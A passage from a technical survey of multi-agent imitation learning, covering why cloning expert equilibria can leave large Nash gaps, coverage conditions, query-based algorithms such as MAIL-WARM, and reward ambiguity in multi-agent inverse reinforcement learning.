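$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)=\underbrace{V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i',\pi^E_{-i})}_{\text{I}}+\underbrace{V_i(\pi_i',\pi^E_{-i})-V_i(\pi^E)}_{\text{II}}+\underbrace{V_i(\pi^E)-V_i(\pi)}_{\text{III}}.$$

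Term II is what the deviation would gain against the experts, which can't be positive if they are in equilibrium. Term III is what the player loses when everyone follows the learned policies instead of the experts', so it is at most the value gap, which ordinary imitation methods can make small. Term I is the deviation's payoff against the learned policies minus its payoff against the experts. If an entrant enters against the coin-flipping clone of an expert incumbent who would always have fought, Terms I, II and III are 1.5, −1 and 0, which add up to the Nash gap of 0.5.

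Term I is the difficulty, because a deviation can lead to states that the demonstrations don't contain. With one agent, a learner can practise in the environment, see where its own mistakes lead and correct them. Access to the environment doesn't remove the difficulty in a game, because the learner can see what happens after a player deviates but not what the experts would have done next.

### Perfect imitation with large regret

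Tang and colleagues use a small game to show how large term I can be. Two players receive the same rewards over $H$ steps, and each chooses among actions 1, 2 and 3. The experts both start with action 1, which leads to a branch that pays nothing. If the first player instead plays 2 while the second plays 1, the game moves to a fork, where the same pair of actions leads to a branch that pays both players 1 per step. Both experts would play 3 at the fork, so a player who deviates alone cannot reach the paying branch. The experts are therefore in equilibrium, and the fork never appears in their demonstrations.

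Suppose a learner copies the experts everywhere except at the fork, where both of its players choose action 1. Its occupancy measure matches the experts' exactly, so its value gap is zero under any rewards. But the first player can switch to action 2 at the start and again at the fork, and collect $H-2$. In a game of 100 steps, the experts' regret is 0 and the learner's is 98. More demonstrations would not change this, since the learner already matches everything they contain.

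Tang and colleagues state their result in terms of a mediator who recommends actions, and the experts' recommendations form a correlated equilibrium. The difficulty does not depend on the mediator, because the recommendations in this game involve no randomness and are therefore also a Nash equilibrium.

The example proves that matching the experts' behaviour doesn't control regret, but showing that a player can be hurt would require a game in which the players' interests conflict. Here the players share their rewards, so the deviation that produces a regret of 98 also makes the other player better off by 98. The experts were stuck in a poor equilibrium, and the learner's error at the fork made it possible to reach a better outcome.

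Conversely, if the learner's regret matches the experts' under every possible reward function, their behaviour matches too. One such function gives a reward of −1 for a single joint action in a single state, and 0 for everything else. A player can always avoid the penalty by refusing to play their part of that action, so the regret equals the expected total penalty, which is proportional to how often the policy takes that action in that state. If the regrets match for every reward function of this kind, so do all the frequencies. Matching regret under the true rewards alone is not enough, as the example of the coin-flipping drivers showed.

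### When matching the experts is enough

The trouble in this game comes entirely from the fork. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if the experts reach every state with positive probability, then a learner that matches their state-action occupancy measure exactly has a Nash gap of zero. The reason is that wherever the experts go, the occupancy measure determines their policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho_\pi(s,a')}\qquad\text{whenever the denominator is positive.}$$

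The probability that a policy takes an action in a given state equals the occupancy measure of that state and action divided by the total occupancy measure of the state. If the experts reach every state with positive probability, a learner that matches their occupancy measure has the same policy and has recovered their equilibrium in full. In a state that the experts never reach, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the occupancy measure does not determine the policy there.

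Some equilibria can't meet the condition that play reaches every state. In the entry game, if the entrant came in even occasionally, the incumbent's reply would affect the incumbent's own payoff. In equilibrium the incumbent would then have to accommodate, and the entrant would do best to enter every time. The only equilibrium that reaches the state after entry is therefore the one without a threat. More generally, an equilibrium that relies on deterrence keeps play away from the states where the deterrent would be visible. Chance can sometimes bring play to those states, for instance if the game starts in a random state.

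Bergerault and colleagues also ask whether matching only the states is enough, ignoring the actions. This matters because some imitation methods work from states alone. The answer is no, even when the experts visit every state. In their example, two players with shared rewards move among three states, starting from one chosen at random. The experts always both choose the first of two actions, spend a third of their time in each state, and earn 2/3 per step on average. In the learned policy, the first player does the same but the second always chooses the other action. The players still spend a third of their time in each state, but mismatched actions cost them 1 per step. By switching back to the experts' action, the second player would gain

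$$\frac{2/3-(-1)}{1-\gamma}=\frac{5/3}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ that is about 167, out of a possible 200.

Unlike the failure at the fork, this one makes the learner's value gap as large as its Nash gap, so a test of payoffs would detect it. The same problem would arise outside games, for a single agent with two actions that lead to the same state but give different rewards, because a reward that depends on actions can't be inferred from states alone.

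Matching states can also fail in a way specific to games, even when rewards depend only on the state. Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails. If they match, the game moves to a state that pays the first player 1 at the second's expense, and if they don't, it moves to a state that does the opposite. In equilibrium both flip fair coins. Now suppose a learned first player always chooses heads while the second still flips a coin. The game visits both states as often as before and average payoffs are unchanged, so you can't tell from the state frequencies which player is randomising. But the second player can switch to tails and win every time, which is worth 99 when $\gamma=0.99$ and the first state is random.

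### No method can recover the missing replies from the data

Freihaut and colleagues point out that the learner in Tang and colleagues' game could have avoided the mistake if it had known the transition dynamics. It could then have determined that action 3 at the fork leads back to the branch in the demonstrations, even if the other player deviates. It would have known how to continue from there, and its Nash gap would have been zero. This example leaves open whether a better algorithm that knows the transition dynamics could always find a safe reply.

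Freihaut and colleagues prove that for every non-interactive algorithm there is a two-player zero-sum game in which the expected Nash gap is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, however much data the algorithm has and even if it knows the transitions.

In the game used in the proof, the experts start with a pair of actions that leads to a path where both players receive zero reward. If either player deviates, the game moves to a state that the experts never visit. Each player has one safe action there. If at least one player takes their safe action, both still receive zero. If neither does, one player loses 1 and the other gains 1 at every later step. The experts would both take their safe actions there, so neither gains by deviating.

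This game has one version for each action that could be the safe one. The versions differ only at the gate, and the demonstrations are the same in all of them. The transitions don't help identify the safe action either, because each pair of actions at the gate leads to a different state, and the experts visited none of these states. In Tang and colleagues' game, by contrast, the safe action led to a state the experts had visited.

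The learner must therefore choose one policy for the gate without knowing which version it is in. Write $\hat\pi_1(a_k\mid s_1)$ for the probability that its first player takes action $a_k$ at the gate $s_1$. Averaged over all the versions, the probability of an unsafe choice is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_1|}\sum_{k}\big(1-\hat\pi_1(a_k\mid s_1)\big)=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_1|},$$

whatever the policy. With three actions, there must be a version in which the first player makes an unsafe choice at least two times in three. The second player has a reply that beats every unsafe choice, and can force the game to the gate by deviating at the start. If the learner copies the experts' opening, and $\gamma=0.99$, this deviation is worth at least 65 to the second player, and the first player loses the same amount. Unlike the regret in Tang and colleagues' game, this is a real loss.

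The argument is the same as the one about replies A and B in the entry game, but with more actions and a longer horizon. It concerns the worst case, in which nothing connects an unseen state to the states in the data and the learner can do no better than chance. Real situations often have such connections. A driver who has never met a car in the wrong lane has probably braked for other obstacles, and a learner that generalises from those cases might respond sensibly. But its success would depend on how closely the new situation resembles those cases, which the demonstrations can't confirm.

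Freihaut and colleagues also ran a small version of this game with seven states. Behavioural cloning failed when the experts never visited the gate, but succeeded when they mixed two equilibria, one of which passes through it. Mixing equilibria harmed the cloned drivers in the earlier example but helped here. Combining the equilibria did no harm because those of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, and the learner could see which action was safe from the equilibrium that passes through the gate.

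### The problem remains when the equilibrium is unique

Having several equilibria plays a part in that proof. A player who heads for the gate against the experts loses nothing, so other equilibria, all worth zero, pass through states missing from the data. If leaving the demonstrated path were always a mistake, the problem might seem to disappear, because a rational opponent would have no apparent reason to enter states the demonstrations don't cover.

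*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) rules this out. It proves that for every non-interactive algorithm there is a zero-sum game of $H$ steps in which the only best response to the expert stays on the demonstrated path, yet the expected Nash gap is at least $(H-1)/60$. The constant is small, but the bound grows in proportion to the length of the game. A deviation that would be a mistake against the expert can be profitable against the learner, because the learner hasn't learned to punish it.

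A change to the entry game shows how this can happen. The entrant's payoffs stay the same, but the incumbent now gains whatever the entrant loses, so it gets 0 if the entrant stays out, 1 if it fights and −2 if it accommodates. The game is now zero-sum, and every equilibrium is worth 0. Fighting is the incumbent's best reply to entry, so it would want to carry out its threat. The entrant's only best response to an incumbent that always fights is to stay out. Under the stricter definition, the game's only equilibrium is for the entrant to stay out and the incumbent to fight if it enters.

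None of this helps a learner that can't tell which reply is the price war. The earlier calculation used only the entrant's payoffs, which haven't changed, so in at least one of the two cases entering is still worth 0.5 or more against the learned incumbent.

Unlike the zero-sum entry game, the driving game has several equilibria but no unseen states. If each pooled clip had a country label, a learner could copy either convention. The entry game has only one equilibrium, so there is nothing for a label to distinguish. The learner already knows that the demonstrations come from that equilibrium, but it still doesn't know what the incumbent would do in a state the demonstrations never reach.

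Missing replies also cause trouble in games that weren't designed for a proof. In the same paper, Freihaut and colleagues tested behavioural cloning on a two-player race on a three-by-three grid. The first player to reach a corner wins 1 and the other loses 1. The game has only 72 states, one for each way of placing the players on different squares, but the clones' Nash gap stayed roughly constant as the number of demonstrations grew. When the experts mixed several equilibria, their play covered more of the grid and the gap was smaller, but it still didn't shrink with more data. The clones learned each state separately, so the test doesn't show how a learner that generalises between similar positions would do.

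These results are the reverse of those for imitating a single agent. Freihaut and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that a single-agent learner can need fewer demonstrations if it knows the transitions, but gains nothing in the worst case from being able to question the expert. In games, knowing the transitions can't make up for a missing reply, but the learner can get that reply by asking the expert.

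## Coverage, dominance and expert queries

Imitation can still yield an approximate equilibrium if the demonstrations happen to contain the missing replies, if those replies don't affect anyone's best response, or if the learner can ask the experts for them.

### Demonstrations that cover deviations

Suppose that in the zero-sum version of the entry game, a clerical error puts the entrant into the market in one play out of a hundred, whatever it decides. The experts keep to the same equilibrium, but some recordings now show the incumbent fighting. A learner has a 37% chance of seeing no entry in 100 recordings, and a less than 1% chance in 500.

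Freihaut and colleagues measure this kind of coverage with the deviation concentrability coefficient. Let $\hat\pi$ be the cloned joint policy, and let player $i$ switch to a best response $\pi_i'$ against it. The coefficient compares how often this deviator would visit each state if the other players were the experts with how often the experts go there themselves:

$$C_i(\hat\pi)=\max_{\pi_i'\ \text{best response to}\ \hat\pi_{-i}}\ \max_s\ \frac{\mu_{(\pi_i',\,\pi^E_{-i})}(s)}{\mu_{\pi^E}(s)}.$$

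An entrant that always enters reaches the state after entry 100 times as often as the experts do, so its coefficient is 100. Without clerical errors, the experts never reach that state and the coefficient is infinite.

The coefficient comes from a bound on cloning in two-player zero-sum games. Write $V$ for the first player's value, and $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ for best responses to the cloned policies. The two players' gains from deviating add up to $V(\pi_1^*,\hat\pi_2)-V(\hat\pi_1,\pi_2^*)$. Because the experts are in equilibrium, $V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^E)\le V(\pi^E)\le V(\pi_1^E,\pi_2^*)$, and therefore

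$$V(\pi_1^*,\hat\pi_2)-V(\hat\pi_1,\pi_2^*)\ \le\ \big[V(\pi_1^*,\hat\pi_2)-V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^E)\big]+\big[V(\pi_1^E,\pi_2^*)-V(\hat\pi_1,\pi_2^*)\big].$$

The left-hand bracket is what a deviating first player gains from facing the clone instead of the expert. With rewards between −1 and 1, it is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the clone's average error in the states that the deviator would visit against the expert. The demonstrations come from the states that the experts visit, so the learner can't estimate this average directly. Averaging over the experts' states instead changes the result by a factor of at most $C_1$. What remains is ordinary estimation: with $S$ states, at most $A$ actions per player and $N$ demonstrations, the error on the experts' states shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{SA/N}$. The same steps work for the other bracket. With probability at least $1-p$, the sum of the two gains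 is at most

$$\big(C_1+C_2\big)\,\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S A\,\log^2(2S/p)}{N}}.$$

This bound is too loose for planning how much data to collect. In a game as large as the three-by-three grid race, with 72 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and the smallest possible coefficients, a 95% guarantee of a gap of 0.1 would take almost 5 trillion demonstrations. The bound is more useful for showing how the error scales. If the coefficients stay finite, halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations.

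Whether the coefficients stay finite depends on the clones. As the zero-sum entry game showed, a move that would be a mistake against the expert may be profitable against the clone, however much data there is. The coefficients therefore may not approach the values computed from the experts' own policies as data accumulates. Freihaut and colleagues at first expected that they would, in which case cloning would work whenever each expert's policy was the only best response to the other's. In their later paper, they instead use $C_{\max}$, the largest coefficient over all policies that the learner might output. They prove that any method working from a fixed dataset needs a number of demonstrations at least proportional to $C_{\max}/\epsilon^2$ to guarantee a Nash gap of $\epsilon$.

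Their proof uses a game with three states. From the start, one player chooses between a state where nothing happens and a state where the two play a variant of matching pennies. The variant has two versions whose values differ by $\epsilon$, and telling them apart takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ observations of the experts' play. Only about one demonstration in $C_{\max}$ reaches that state, so the lower bound is on the order of $C_{\max}/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations. The upper bound for cloning is on the order of $C_{\max}^2/\epsilon^2$, which has the best possible dependence on $\epsilon$ but an extra factor of $C_{\max}$ that may be avoidable. In simulations of this game, the clones did worse as the experts visited the matching-pennies state less often, even though the coefficient computed from the experts' own policies stayed the same.

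Finite concentrability is a weaker requirement than the one in Tang and colleagues' earlier analysis, where the experts must visit every state with frequency at least $\beta$. The earlier requirement caps each ratio at $1/\beta$, but it also requires coverage of states that no single deviator could reach. Still, $C_{\max}$ is difficult to calculate even for the grid race, and Freihaut and colleagues list computing it efficiently as an open problem. Someone with a fixed dataset usually can't check whether the guarantee applies.

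### Generalising from similar states

The results so far treat each state as unrelated to the others. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* instead describes each state and action by $d$ numerical features. It studies linear Markov games, where each player's expected rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in these features when the other players follow the experts' policies.

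Coverage then becomes a matter of features. Let $\bar\varphi$ be the average feature vector that a deviator would meet against the experts, and $\Lambda$ the average of $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over the demonstrations. The new coefficient is the largest value of

$$\sqrt{\bar\varphi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\bar\varphi}$$

over the relevant deviations. It can be small even if a deviator reaches states missing from the data, provided their features resemble those of states the experts visited.

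Features can also be too coarse. Giving every state and action the same feature lowers the coefficient to its minimum of 1, but such a feature can't describe a game in which the next state depends on the current one.

In tests on the grid race, whether cloning worked depended on the features. It failed with a separate feature for each of the 288 combinations of state and action, and with 80 features based on similarities between positions. With 262 features from a linear neural network, the Nash gap went to zero. Generalisation can therefore supply missing replies in a game where learning each state separately never does. But a good fit to the demonstrations doesn't show which features will work, because both failed versions fitted the training data perfectly.

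### Dominant strategies and stable best responses

Coverage is unnecessary if each expert's policy is a best response whatever the others do. The experts are then in a dominant-strategy equilibrium, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in this case

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi)\le\frac{2n\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Against the clones, a deviator can do no better than play the expert's own policy, so the Nash gap is the difference between $V_i(\pi_i^E,\pi_{-i})$ and $V_i(\pi)$. Both values are close to $V_i(\pi^E)$ because every player follows either an expert's policy or a clone of it. The usual argument for the value gap bounds how far each value is from $V_i(\pi^E)$, and it requires only the cloning error in states the experts visit.

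The result is twice the corresponding bound on the value gap, and just as loose. Dominance is also a strong assumption, because it means that players don't need to anticipate one another, whereas in the driving game and the stag hunt the best action depends entirely on what the other player does.

Bergerault and colleagues relax the assumption by asking how far best responses move when the other players' policies change slightly. A game is $\delta$-continuous at $\pi^E$ if, for every player $i$ and every $\epsilon>0$,

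$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi^E}}\big\|\pi_{-i}(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_{-i}^E(\cdot\mid s)\big\|_1\le\epsilon\ \ \Longrightarrow\ \ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi^E}}\big\|\pi_i^*(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_i^E(\cdot\mid s)\big\|_1\le\delta(\epsilon)$$

for every best response $\pi_i^*$ to $\pi_{-i}$. The Nash gap is then at most

$$\frac{2n\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}+\delta(\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}})}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Under dominance $\delta$ is zero. Its largest possible value is 2, which makes the bound useless.

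In the driving game, if the experts both keep left, keeping left remains the only best response until the other driver goes right half the time, which is an error of 1. So $\delta(\epsilon)=0$ for any smaller error, and the bound is as good as under dominance. If the experts flip coins, however, the slightest bias in one driver's coin makes one side strictly better for the other driver. Moving from a fair coin to always choosing that side is a change of 1, so $\delta(\epsilon)$ is at least 1 however small the error. The bound is then uninformative, even though accurately cloned coin flips are close to equilibrium. The same happens whenever an equilibrium requires a player to randomise in a state the experts visit, because the player must then be indifferent between the actions.

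Missing replies also produce a jump in $\delta$. In the zero-sum entry game without clerical errors, a coin-flipping incumbent has a cloning error of zero because the experts never reach the state where it goes wrong, but it changes the entrant's best response from staying out to entering. Such jumps can occur even when the experts visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues construct games of this kind in which one important state has so little weight in the discounted average that a mistake there barely raises the cloning error. The mistake can still give another player a best response that differs from the expert's policy in every state.

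They suggest that adding a bonus for randomness to the players' rewards would smooth these jumps. The guarantee would then apply to the equilibrium of a modified game.

Bergerault and colleagues' hardness result is about a different quantity, the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error in the occupancy measure. Computing it means searching over all the game's equilibria and over all policies at the given distance from each. They prove that this is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player normal-form game, even when the payoffs are known. The result matters less for checking a particular clone, because in a known game, solving one Markov decision process per player gives the clone's Nash gap efficiently.

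### Large populations

In a mean-field game, no single player can shift the population distribution, so one player's deviation can't lead the others into unfamiliar states. But if all the learners make the same small mistake, the distribution can drift away from the experts'.

Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*. If the population affects only rewards, as when a crowded place is less pleasant, imitation is about as easy as with one agent. Over $H$ steps, a cloning error of $\epsilon$ gives a Nash gap of order $\epsilon H^2$, and matching the occupancy measure to within $\epsilon$ gives a gap of order $\epsilon H$. If the population also affects transitions, as when traffic slows every car down, the bounds for both methods grow exponentially with $H$.

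To see why, let $e_t$ be the total absolute difference between the learners' and the experts' populations at step $t$, and let $L$ measure how strongly transition probabilities respond to the population. Then

$$e_{t+1}\le(1+L)\,e_t+\epsilon.$$

With $L=0$, the populations differ by at most $100\epsilon$ after 100 steps. With $L=0.1$, the bound rises to about $138{,}000\epsilon$. These are upper bounds, so the actual differences may be smaller.

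Earlier adversarial methods hold the population fixed at the experts' distribution and train one learner inside it. Even perfect behaviour in that fixed population doesn't determine what happens when everyone adopts the learned policy. Ramponi and colleagues propose letting the population change with the policy during training, which makes each training problem one of controlling a whole population. The resulting bound grows only with the square of $H$, but they left designing a practical algorithm to later work.

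### Trying every deviation

A learner that can query the experts does not have to rely on the demonstrations for coverage. In the entry game, it only has to ask what the incumbent would do if the entrant entered. In larger games, the hard part is deciding which deviations to ask about.

BLADES is one of two algorithms by Tang and colleagues. In each round, it runs the current policy once for every way each player might deviate, and asks the expert for recommended actions in all the states these runs reach. The loss for the round is the cloning error under the worst deviation. The algorithm then picks a new policy with a low total loss over all the rounds so far.

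Their other algorithm, MALICE, makes no queries. It runs the same deviations to see where they lead, then reweights the existing demonstrations so that a state counts for more if deviators visit it more often than the experts do. This works only if the experts visit every state.

For both algorithms, Tang and colleagues bound the regret gap by a multiple of $\epsilon uH$, where $\epsilon$ is the final loss, $H$ is the number of steps, and $u$ limits how much harm a single wrong step can do if the experts take over afterwards. In a game where one mistake causes a crash that nobody can recover from, $u$ may be as large as $H$. Their bound for ordinary cloning is larger by a factor of $1/\beta$. MALICE's improvement comes partly from defining $\epsilon$ with a loss that is harder to reduce. A state that deviators visit 100 times as often as the experts gets a weight of 100 in that loss, and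 the learner has few demonstrations of it. The lower bound of $C_{\max}/\epsilon^2$ also applies to MALICE.

The number of deviations makes both algorithms impractical. In Tang and colleagues' setting, a deviation specifies what a player does in each state after each possible recommendation. With 10 states and 3 actions, each player has $3^{30}$ deviations, or about 200 trillion. Tang and colleagues ran no experiments and left practical versions to future work.

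### Finding the deviations that matter

MAIL-BRO, by Freihaut and colleagues, considers only the most profitable deviations. It relies on a best-response oracle, a procedure that returns a best response to any given policy. In each round, the oracle supplies a best response to each player's current policy. For each player, the algorithm plays the current policy against that response, samples one of the states visited, asks the expert for an action there, and makes that action more likely in the learned policy. At the end, it outputs the policies from a randomly chosen round.

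The oracle is a strong assumption, because best responses depend on rewards, which an imitation learner doesn't know. MURMAIL, from the same paper, does without it. Instead of looking for the opponent who would profit most from a clone's mistakes, it trains an opponent to steer the game towards states where the clone and the expert disagree. For the first player's clone, the opponent's reward in state $s$ is the squared distance between $\hat\pi_1(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\pi_1^E(\cdot\mid s)$. The learner can estimate this without knowing the expert's probabilities, by asking for two independent actions $A$ and $A'$ and computing

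$$\mathbf{1}\{A=A'\}-2\,\hat\pi_1(A\mid s)+\sum_a\hat\pi_1(a\mid s)^2.$$

On average this equals the squared distance. For example, if the expert always fights and the clone flips a coin, the average is $1-1+0.5=0.5$. Training this opponent is a single-agent reinforcement learning problem, but MURMAIL must solve a new one for each player in every round, with fresh queries each time.

The later paper by Freihaut and colleagues, from October 2025, removes the repetition. Its algorithm, MAIL-WARM, first fixes one player to the expert's policy and trains the other to reach each state at each time step, ignoring the game's real rewards. It then picks at random from the resulting policies, plays them against the expert, and records the expert's actions. It repeats this with the roles reversed, then clones both experts from the new recordings. Except in states that are almost impossible to reach,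 a deviator can visit a state-action pair at most $2SAH$ times as often as the pair appears in these recordings. This known bound replaces $C_{\max}$, which is unknown and may be infinite.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. $H$ is the length of the game, or $1/(1-\gamma)$ when later rewards are discounted.

| Method | What it needs | Expert data for a Nash gap of $\epsilon$ | Extra data to halve the gap |
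|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Finite $C_{\max}$ | $H^4SA\,C_{\max}^2/\epsilon^2$ | 4 times |
| MAIL-BRO | Queries, best-response oracle | $H^4SA^2/\epsilon^4$ | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | Queries | $H^{12}S^4A^5/\epsilon^8$ | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | Queries | $H^7S^3A^3/\epsilon^2$ | 4 times |

Freihaut and colleagues prove that even with queries no method can improve on $1/\epsilon^2$. The best dependence on the number of states, actions and steps is still unknown. They also sketch versions of MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM for more than two players and for games that aren't zero-sum, in which the number of queries doesn't grow exponentially with the number of players.

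The experiments fit the theory. In the seven-state game where cloning fails, MURMAIL reduced the Nash gap. When the experts mixed equilibria and so covered the important states, cloning learned faster than MURMAIL. On the grid race, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM kept improving with more queries, while the clones did not. MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL.

### Larger games

MAIL-WARM sets a separate training problem for every state and time step, which is infeasible in a game with millions of positions. For linear Markov games, *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* replaces those problems with an exploration bonus. One player follows the expert's policy, while the other earns a reward for reaching combinations of features that are rare in the data so far. The algorithm then clones the expert from the resulting data. It needs on the order of $H^7d^4/\epsilon^2$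 queries, regardless of the number of states. On the grid race, it reduced the Nash gap with both the 288 separate features and the 80 relational features on which ordinary cloning had failed. It learned faster with the smaller set.

A version for neural networks, DQN-Explore-BC, takes its features from the last layer of a network that predicts future exploration bonuses. In noughts and crosses it reduced the Nash gap, while a cloned network did not. Connect Four is too large for the Nash gap to be calculated exactly, so the test was how often the learned first player beat an approximate best response and five versions of a perfect solver with increasing amounts of noise.

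| Opponent | DQN-Explore-BC | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 21% | 0% |
| Solver, least noise | 32% | 0% |
| Solver, second noise level | 60% | 5% |
| Solver, third noise level | 81% | 21% |
| Solver, fourth noise level | 92% | 40% |
| Solver, most noise | 97% | 54% |

The learned policy improves greatly on cloning but is still far from equilibrium. It wins only 21% of games against an approximate best response, while a perfect copy of the expert would have won every game, because the first player can force a win in Connect Four.

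### Who answers the queries

In these experiments, the expert was a program playing a precomputed equilibrium. Human experts may not have a settled answer for a situation they have never faced, and they may not act as they say they would. In the original entry game, an incumbent asked in advance might sincerely say that it would fight, but then accommodate once the entrant arrived because accommodating has a higher payoff. A learner that copied the stated plan would reproduce the equilibrium. A learner that instead sent in an entrant and recorded the incumbent's response would learn to accommodate, and a cloned entrant that stays out could then gain by entering.

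All the answers must also come from the same equilibrium. Answers from drivers in countries with opposite conventions would cause the same mismatches as pooled recordings, unless the learner knew which country each answer came from.

A learner that queries a consistent expert learns that expert's equilibrium, even when the game has a better one. In the stag hunt, for example, learners that imitate experts who always hunt hare will also hunt hare, although both players would earn more if they hunted stag together. Because the expert supplies actions but not payoffs, the learner cannot tell whether those actions would still be an equilibrium if the rules changed.

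## One observed equilibrium fits many reward functions

A learner that knew the players' rewards could work out how they would act if the rules changed. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a three-by-three grid where two players each try to reach their own goal. They compared policies cloned from experts with policies trained on rewards recovered from the same experts. Cloning did better at first in the original grid. But with an obstacle added in the middle, the cloned first player never reached its goal, and the clones had the largest possible Nash gap. Policies trained on the recovered rewards in the altered grid did better, especially with more data.

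Rewards that explain an equilibrium may not be the ones that produced it, even if the learner knows the experts' policies exactly in every state.

### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains all reward functions under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi define it for Markov games using the stricter kind of equilibrium, which requires a best response from every state. Write $V_i^r(s;\pi)$ for player $i$'s value from state $s$ under the rewards $r$. The set is then

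$$\mathcal{R}(\pi^E)=\Big\{r:\ V_i^{r}(s;\pi^E)\ \ge\ V_i^{r}(s;\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^E)\ \text{ for all } i,\ s,\ \pi_i'\Big\}.$$

It always includes constant reward functions, such as the all-zero reward. Excluding them still leaves a very large set. Suppose the experts play a pure equilibrium, and take a joint action $a$ in which everyone except possibly player $i$ does what the experts would do in state $s$. Player $i$'s feasible rewards for such joint actions have the form

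$$r_i(s,a)=V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')-\ell_i(s,a).$$

Here $P$ gives the transition probabilities, $V_i$ can be any function of the state, and $\ell_i(s,a)\ge 0$ is what player $i$ loses by not taking the expert's action. This loss is zero if player $i$ takes the expert's action.

The same formula applies to a single agent. In a game, $r_i$ can also take any value when another player departs from the experts' actions. Freihaut and Ramponi's printed formula covers those joint actions too, with $\ell_i$ set to zero. Taken literally, it would exclude the true stag hunt from the rewards that explain two players hunting stag, because it would give a hunter the same payoff for every outcome in which the partner catches a hare. Their worked examples correctly leave these rewards unrestricted.

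This freedom grows quickly with the number of actions. In a one-state game where two players have ten actions each, a pure equilibrium constrains only the ten payoffs that each player could get against the other's observed action. Each player's other 90 payoffs can take any value.

### What two stag hunters reveal

In the stag hunt, hunting stag pays 4 with a partner and 0 alone, while hare always pays 3. If a learner sees both hunters choose stag, a reward function has to pass only two comparisons to be feasible:

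$$r_1(\text{Stag},\text{Stag})\ge r_1(\text{Hare},\text{Stag}),\qquad r_2(\text{Stag},\text{Stag})\ge r_2(\text{Stag},\text{Hare}).$$

Neither comparison involves a hunter's payoffs when the partner hunts hare. Freihaut and Ramponi give two games that pass both. In one, hunting stag is better whatever the partner does:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

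In this game, both players hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. Training on its rewards would still produce two stag hunters, who are in equilibrium in the true game. The error would show up only if the learner were paired with a new partner who hunts hare. The learner would keep hunting stag and get nothing, when it could get 3 by hunting hare.

The other game has equilibria that the true stag hunt lacks:

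| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In this game, one player hunting stag while the other hunts hare is an equilibrium. A learner that solved the game could settle on that outcome. In the true game, the lone stag hunter would get 0 and could earn 3 by switching to hare, so the Nash gap would be 3.

### Equilibria that exist only in the recovered game

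Proposition 3.4 of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper extends this failure to long games. It concerns a learner that recovers feasible, non-constant rewards from one equilibrium and then finds an equilibrium of the recovered game. There is a game in which that equilibrium has a Nash gap of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ under the true rewards, even if the learner knows the experts' policies and the transitions exactly.

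In the game used in the proof, two players each choose action 1 or 2 at the start, and their choices determine which of three states they stay in forever. The table gives the rewards for the first step and for every later step.

| First actions | True rewards at the start | True reward per later step | Recovered rewards at the start | Recovered reward per later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
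| 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 1 | −2, −2 | −1 |

The true game has two pure equilibria, one for each way of matching. The experts both choose action 1, which is also an equilibrium under the recovered rewards, but so are the two mismatches. If the learner adopts the mismatch (1, 2), both players receive zero reward at every step of the true game. The first player could switch to action 2 and receive 2 immediately and 1 at every later step. With $\gamma=0.99$, switching would gain $2+99=101$. A learner that picked uniformly among the recovered game's three pure equilibria would choose a mismatch two times in three.

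Both this example and the second recovered stag hunt depend on ties, in which a player gets the same reward from either action when the other player takes the expert's action. Requiring the expert's action to be strictly better would remove the false equilibria in both, but in other games false equilibria can arise without ties. Suppose two friends each go to one of three cafés every day and get a reward of 1 each if they meet, and the experts always choose the first café. A feasible reward function could give both friends 1 when they meet at the first café or when one goes to the second and the other to the third, and 0 otherwise. The experts' behaviour is then a strict equilibrium, but so is one friend always going to the second café while the other goes to the third. These two never meet, so in the true game either could gain 1 a day by joining the other. The Nash gap is $1/(1-\gamma)$,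 or 100 when $\gamma=0.99$.

Freihaut and Ramponi also measured how often false equilibria appear. In each of 10,000 runs on the game from their proof, they took an equilibrium, recovered a reward function that explains it, and compared the equilibria of the recovered game with the original ones. They also picked a random equilibrium of the recovered game and calculated its Nash gap under the true rewards. New equilibria appeared, and players could gain by deviating from them in the original game. How often this happens depends on how the algorithm chooses among feasible rewards. Both ways of matching are already equilibria of this game, so any new pure equilibrium must be a mismatch. If the observed equilibrium is pure, a mismatch can be an equilibrium only if the recovered rewards contain a tie. No new pure equilibria appeared when the experts' play was noisy, although *Decoding Rewards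 in Competitive Games* (2026) shows that noisy play may still leave more than one feasible reward function.

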